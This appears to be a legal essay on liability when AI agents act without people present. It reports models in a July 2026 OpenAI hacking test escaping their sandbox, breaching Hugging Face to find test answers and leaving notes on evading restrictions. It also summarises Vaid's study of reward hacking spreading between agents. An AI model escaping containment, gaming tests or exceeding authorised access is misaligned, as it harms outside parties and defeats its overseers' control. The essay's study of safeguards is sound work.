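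Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, want regulators to phase in a complete ban on human driving because it causes so many deaths and so much congestion. They admit that people would lose an activity they value and share with strangers of every kind. Gail Gottehrer, a lawyer quoted in the same TU-Automotive article as Clamann, says that nobody has a right to drive, since it requires a licence that the state can restrict or revoke. That is a reasonable answer to a driver who objects to losing a lane, but not to a pedestrian, because walking doesn't require a licence.

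City Observatory accepts that automated vehicles might deserve their own lanes but thinks they should pay for them. This seems right, for much the same reason that Shavell's tax does. A company that gets a public lane for free has no reason to consider what the lane was worth to everyone who used it before. A charge per mile would give it one, and the city could spend the money on footbridges and better crossings for the people shut out of the lane.

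Cities may not have the power to decide how to adapt their streets for robots. Woo, Whittington and Arkin (2018), in *Urban Robotics*, argued that a street's design may matter as much to a robot's success as the robot's own design, and that local residents bear the costs of adapting the street. They warned that state laws and proposed federal ones could take decisions about those streets away from local governments. A city could then have to make room for the machines without being able to charge their operators for the space.

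## AI agents that work where no person is present

Closing a street to people takes away a space they already use. A software environment can be empty from the start, so it seems the easiest zone to keep people out of. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. If it works only in software, nobody can walk into its path. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that virtual AI can still cause harm, but not directly in the physical world.

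The people an AI agent harms are usually somewhere else and may not know that the agent exists. They are more like the cyclist outside the freight yard than the woman who cut through the yard.

### Three places without people

A testing sandbox is one place where an AI agent works with no person present. A developer runs the agent there to find out what it can do, and nothing it does should affect anything outside.

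Another is an automated back office. Suppose AI agents handle the haulage company's accounts overnight. They match invoices to deliveries, pay suppliers, remind customers about unpaid bills and delete old records, and no employee reviews any of this before it takes effect.

A third such setting is a market or forum for agents only. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. In one example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment in virtual currency. This sandbox is much less closed than the kind used for testing. Tomašev and colleagues write that a completely sealed one would be "useless", because the agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They expect a large and leaky agent economy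 to emerge by accident unless somebody designs a better one.

Some online forums are already meant for AI agents to post on and people only to read, such as Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

### The yard's three accidents in software

Each of the accidents at the freight yard has a rough counterpart in these settings:

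| | Someone gets in without permission | A maintainer goes in | An effect gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sandbox | An outsider tampers with the test | An engineer changes a setting while the agent is running | The agent breaks into another company's systems |
| Automated back office | A fraudster plants a false invoice | An accountant corrects a payment and an agent sends it again | Money goes to the wrong supplier |
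| Agent market or forum | A person posts while posing as an agent | A moderator changes the rules while agents are trading | A price crash spreads to ordinary markets |

The first column fits the older law badly because someone who breaks into a computer system mostly endangers others, whereas the woman in the yard mostly endangered herself. In February 2026, the security firm Wiz reported that an unsecured Moltbook database had exposed about 35,000 email addresses and would have let an outsider post as any agent on the site, which put the agents' owners at risk rather than the outsider.

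The accountant in the second column is doing the same kind of job as the technician who freed the trailer coupling. She needs a form of lockout, such as a way to suspend the agents' access to the bank account so that only she can restore it. Without it, an agent may repeat the payment while she is correcting it. But the error won't injure her, and the loss falls on her employer or on someone outside the company.

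So accidents in the first two columns tend to cause serious harm through the third. Payments, messages and deletions affect people who never entered a closed zone, so the operator can't blame them for being there. They may be careless in other ways, such as by ignoring an obvious error in a message, but comparative fault will matter less than it did for Uddin.

Payments and reminders are supposed to leave the office, whereas the tractor was never supposed to leave the yard, so "escape" is not quite the right word for most of these cases. Only the test sandbox is really like the fenced yard. A wrong payment goes out the same way as the right ones. Blackburn's rule in *Rylands*, that the keeper of a dangerous thing must keep it in, makes little sense for a system whose job is to send things out. In a back office, a more useful duty would cover what the agents send, how much of it, and how quickly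 someone can stop them.

### An escape from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their safety filters to measure their full ability and was relying on a sandbox to confine them. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). They had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found its agents had breached four other services.

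Unlike the cyclist, who could see whose tractor hit him, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the intrusion when it announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that, during such an interval, a victim may have to make decisions about notifying regulators, clients and insurers without knowing whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. OpenAI itself took roughly ten days after the escape to discover that its own test was the source, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

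The law firm HSF Kramer thinks courts could decide a claim for the losses by asking the familiar questions of duty, breach and causation. OpenAI has said it did not foresee what the agents would do, but negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The sandbox is evidence on this point, as the wall between the robots was evidence against Prodomax. A developer that confines its models during a hacking test evidently knows they might attack something outside. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward made a similar point to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

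The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which helps OpenAI because a reasonable developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. A claimant would have a stronger case by asking why nobody noticed them getting out. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems during these tests. Lowenstein Sandler also cites a Reuters report that in earlier testing one agent had left notes for later versions of itself about getting around OpenAI's restrictions. If that report is right, OpenAI had some warning.

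A claimant might try to avoid these questions through *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer knew nothing about them. HSF Kramer says nobody has tested whether this extends to AI agents. An obvious difficulty is that the employee must have committed a wrong, and an agent that isn't a legal person can't commit one.

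Criminal law is harder to apply. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Act where a developer negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system without meaning to attack anyone.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

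Anderson reports that agents in the July incident cited what other agents were doing as a reason to continue. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how bad behaviour spreads.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those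 that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record that agents saw nearly always marked the earlier cheat as rejected, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

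Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number was 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. A warning had much less effect once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. They also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

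Nobody outside the experiments lost anything, but agents working for a company could cause outsiders to lose money. Suppose the haulage company's agents write a program to calculate what each supplier is owed, and a faulty test rejects the correct version. One agent writes a version that passes by underpaying small suppliers, and the others copy it into the programs for other depots. Hundreds of suppliers would then be short of money, even though no person went near the system.

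The study would help those suppliers argue that the company was careless. An operator who has read it knows that rejecting a bad piece of work isn't enough if other agents can still see it. The operator could remove the work from the shared record, or post a warning beside it, with almost no effort. If the reviewing software had logged dozens of rejected cheats, the company would also struggle to deny knowing about them, for the same reasons that a camera's live classification might count as knowledge.

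The suppliers would have an easier case against one company than against the participants in an open market. If the haulage company runs all the agents, it doesn't matter which agent cheated first. In a forum with thousands of owners, one owner's agent may set the example and another's may do the damage. The second owner is the more natural defendant because its agent made the payment or sent the message, but that owner would blame the first owner or the business that runs the forum. Tomašev and colleagues say that no single participant controls how permeable an agent economy is. A claimant would therefore have trouble finding one party responsible for the whole boundary, as the British Railways Board was for its broken fence.

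### When the only loss is money

Tort law compensates people for injury and property damage much more readily than for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1973, workmen digging up a road carelessly cut the power to a factory that was melting metal. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 of profit it would have made by processing four more batches if the power had stayed on. That loss was purely financial because it did not result from damage to the owner's property.

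Suppose one of the haulage company's agents wrongly tells a port that the next day's deliveries are cancelled. The port gives the company's slots to someone else, and a factory waiting for parts stands idle. If the factory's owner has no contract with the haulage company, it probably can't recover anything in negligence in England, however careless the company was. If the company's tractor had knocked down the factory's wall instead, the owner could have claimed for the wall and for the production lost as a result.

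The usual reason for this rule is that one mistake can cause financial losses to so many people that liability would have no sensible limit. That concern applies strongly to agents, which can send thousands of messages before anyone checks them. But the number of messages is also why the losses may be large, and the rule leaves those losses with people who could not have prevented them. French law has no such general rule and compensates financial loss more freely, so the factory would have a better chance there if it could prove fault and a sufficiently direct link to its loss.

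Even countries with the rule make important exceptions. A supplier with a contract can sue for the price if an agent pays the wrong firm. A business may also be liable for a careless statement that it expects someone to rely on.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer from its website's chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to the answer, Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

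Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

Insure Your Agent, a commercial guide, overstates the importance of *Moffatt* by calling it a landmark. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a question, whereas an agent acts. The tribunal's reasoning still extends naturally to an agent that promises a customer a refund on the haulage company's behalf, but less easily to the idle factory, which never dealt with the company.

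California has put part of the same idea into law. California Legislature's *AB 316* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions*. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was to blame.

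### What the European directive covers

Because the EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, it covers AI agents, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet. For agents that work only in software, the difficulty is the list of harms that count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
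- the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a defective agent wipes a family's photographs from an online storage account, the family can recover the cost of restoring them, though there may be no loss if a free backup exists. A company can't claim if the same agent wipes its customer records, and Hugging Face couldn't either. A purely financial loss, such as money that an agent sends to the wrong account, can't be claimed on its own.

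The directive therefore makes it easier to claim for the harms that agents working where no person is present are least likely to cause. It can still help some people harmed by these agents, because data loss is a realistic risk and an agent that harasses someone with false debt claims might cause a recognised psychological illness. But the directive was clearly designed for products that hurt people or break things.

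A claim under the directive is also mainly a claim against the maker. Insure Your Agent says that businesses deploying agents face liability under the directive too, which is too broad. The haulage company is not the maker of another firm's agents if it merely uses them. It is a maker if it develops agents for its own use, and may become one if it substantially changes another firm's agents and supplies them to others.

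Countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, which is the law claimants sue under. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more with other kinds of loss. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The directive would have made fault easier to prove in countries that already allowed claims for financial loss, but it would not have created a right to compensation for such loss elsewhere. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it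 would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

According to *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, by European Commission researchers Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), even an expert with access to the defendant's logs, documents and training data could struggle to prove fault or a defect. The paper covers cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and deliberately leaves out cases involving only software. Proof may be somewhat easier in software-only cases. A bank's records show exactly which payment an agent made and when, even if nobody can say why. The claimant may then be able to argue that a careful operator would have blocked a payment of that size, whatever the reason for it.

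### Fences made of words

A person walking towards a railway can usually see the rails, even where there is no fence, but someone who receives an email from an AI agent may have no sign that an agent sent it or that the agent has permission to make promises. The older cases often depended on what a person ignored, such as a sign, a wall or a whistle. If the boundary is invisible, the operator loses most of its arguments about the victim's conduct, because the victim had no warning to ignore.

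Online businesses usually mark boundaries with terms of service. These work like the sign in the yard example, except that a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If the haulage company's supplier agreements limited its liability for its agents' mistakes, a court might enforce that limit against the suppliers, but normally not against the idle factory, which never agreed to it.

Terms of service can also exclude AI agents from sites that are open to people. Amazon, for example, wanted to keep the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser off its shopping site. The assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes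 & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

Amazon's lawyers used the language of trespass against Perplexity. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, demanded that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued in November 2025, and its complaint called Perplexity "no different than any other intruder", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American law against unauthorised access to computers.

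Amazon won the first round on 9 March 2026, when Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon likely to succeed even if its customers had given the assistant permission. On this view, a customer could not let the assistant into Amazon's site, just as a visiting driver could not invite a friend into the freight yard.

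Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. At the hearing, Judge Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key to enter with. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the court rejected that analogy and lifted the order. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and held that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer had an account, so there was no intruder. The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

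Ropes & Gray notes that the assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as the customer's request, which weakens this reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does. At some level of involvement, the provider would become the one acting, but the ruling doesn't define that level.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit can continue in the lower court. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon may still use its terms of service against its own customers.

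The ruling doesn't decide who pays when an agent causes harm. The judges said they were not addressing whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims", and remarked that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. If other courts treat agents as tools, the haulage company will find it difficult to blame its overnight agents, because no customer directs them and the company is their only user. OpenAI would be in a similar position, since it made the escaped models and ran the test. Calling the models tools would help attribute their actions to OpenAI, though it would not prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion.

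### What an operator should be able to show

Unlike the operator of a fenced yard, an operator of AI agents has no physical barrier to show a court, so it needs records of its safeguards. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to centre on the record of which safeguards were in place and why.

The haulage company's records should start with a list of every account, database and outside service that its agents can reach, and who approved each one. After Vaid's experiments, it would be hard to argue that an instruction such as "accounts work only" is enough without a barrier, such as a bank login that can pay only approved suppliers. If someone relaxes a safeguard for a test, the company should record who authorised the change and what replaced the safeguard.

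It should also know how much can cross the boundary before anyone can react. This resembles the minimum distance between a person and a robot. Suppose the agents can make 200 payments an hour of up to €1,000 each, and they run for 14 hours before an employee arrives. The largest possible loss is

200 × €1,000 × 14 = €2.8 million.

If someone on call could stop payments within half an hour of the first bad one, the loss would be limited to €100,000. A cap of €20,000 a night would reduce it further, even if nobody noticed a problem. The harm from messages and deletions is harder to total, but the company can hold unusual messages until morning and keep deleted records recoverable for a month.

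A person with the authority and the means to stop the agents has to monitor them, though software can do part of the monitoring. Anderson recommends using a monitoring model that differs from the agents, ideally one from a different model family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. If the monitor rejects a piece of work, it should also keep other agents from copying that work. In the OpenAI case, the problem lasted ten days while nobody connected an alarm at one company with a test at another.

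Finally, an injured person must be able to find someone who can pay. A truck has a number plate and, in Europe, usually compulsory insurance, but an agent may have neither. The haulage company could have its agents identify themselves and give a contact who can correct mistakes. It should agree with the maker in advance on who bears which losses, although this won't bind a stranger who sues. It also needs to check what its insurance covers, because a policy limited to injury and physical damage won't pay for most of what these agents can do wrong.
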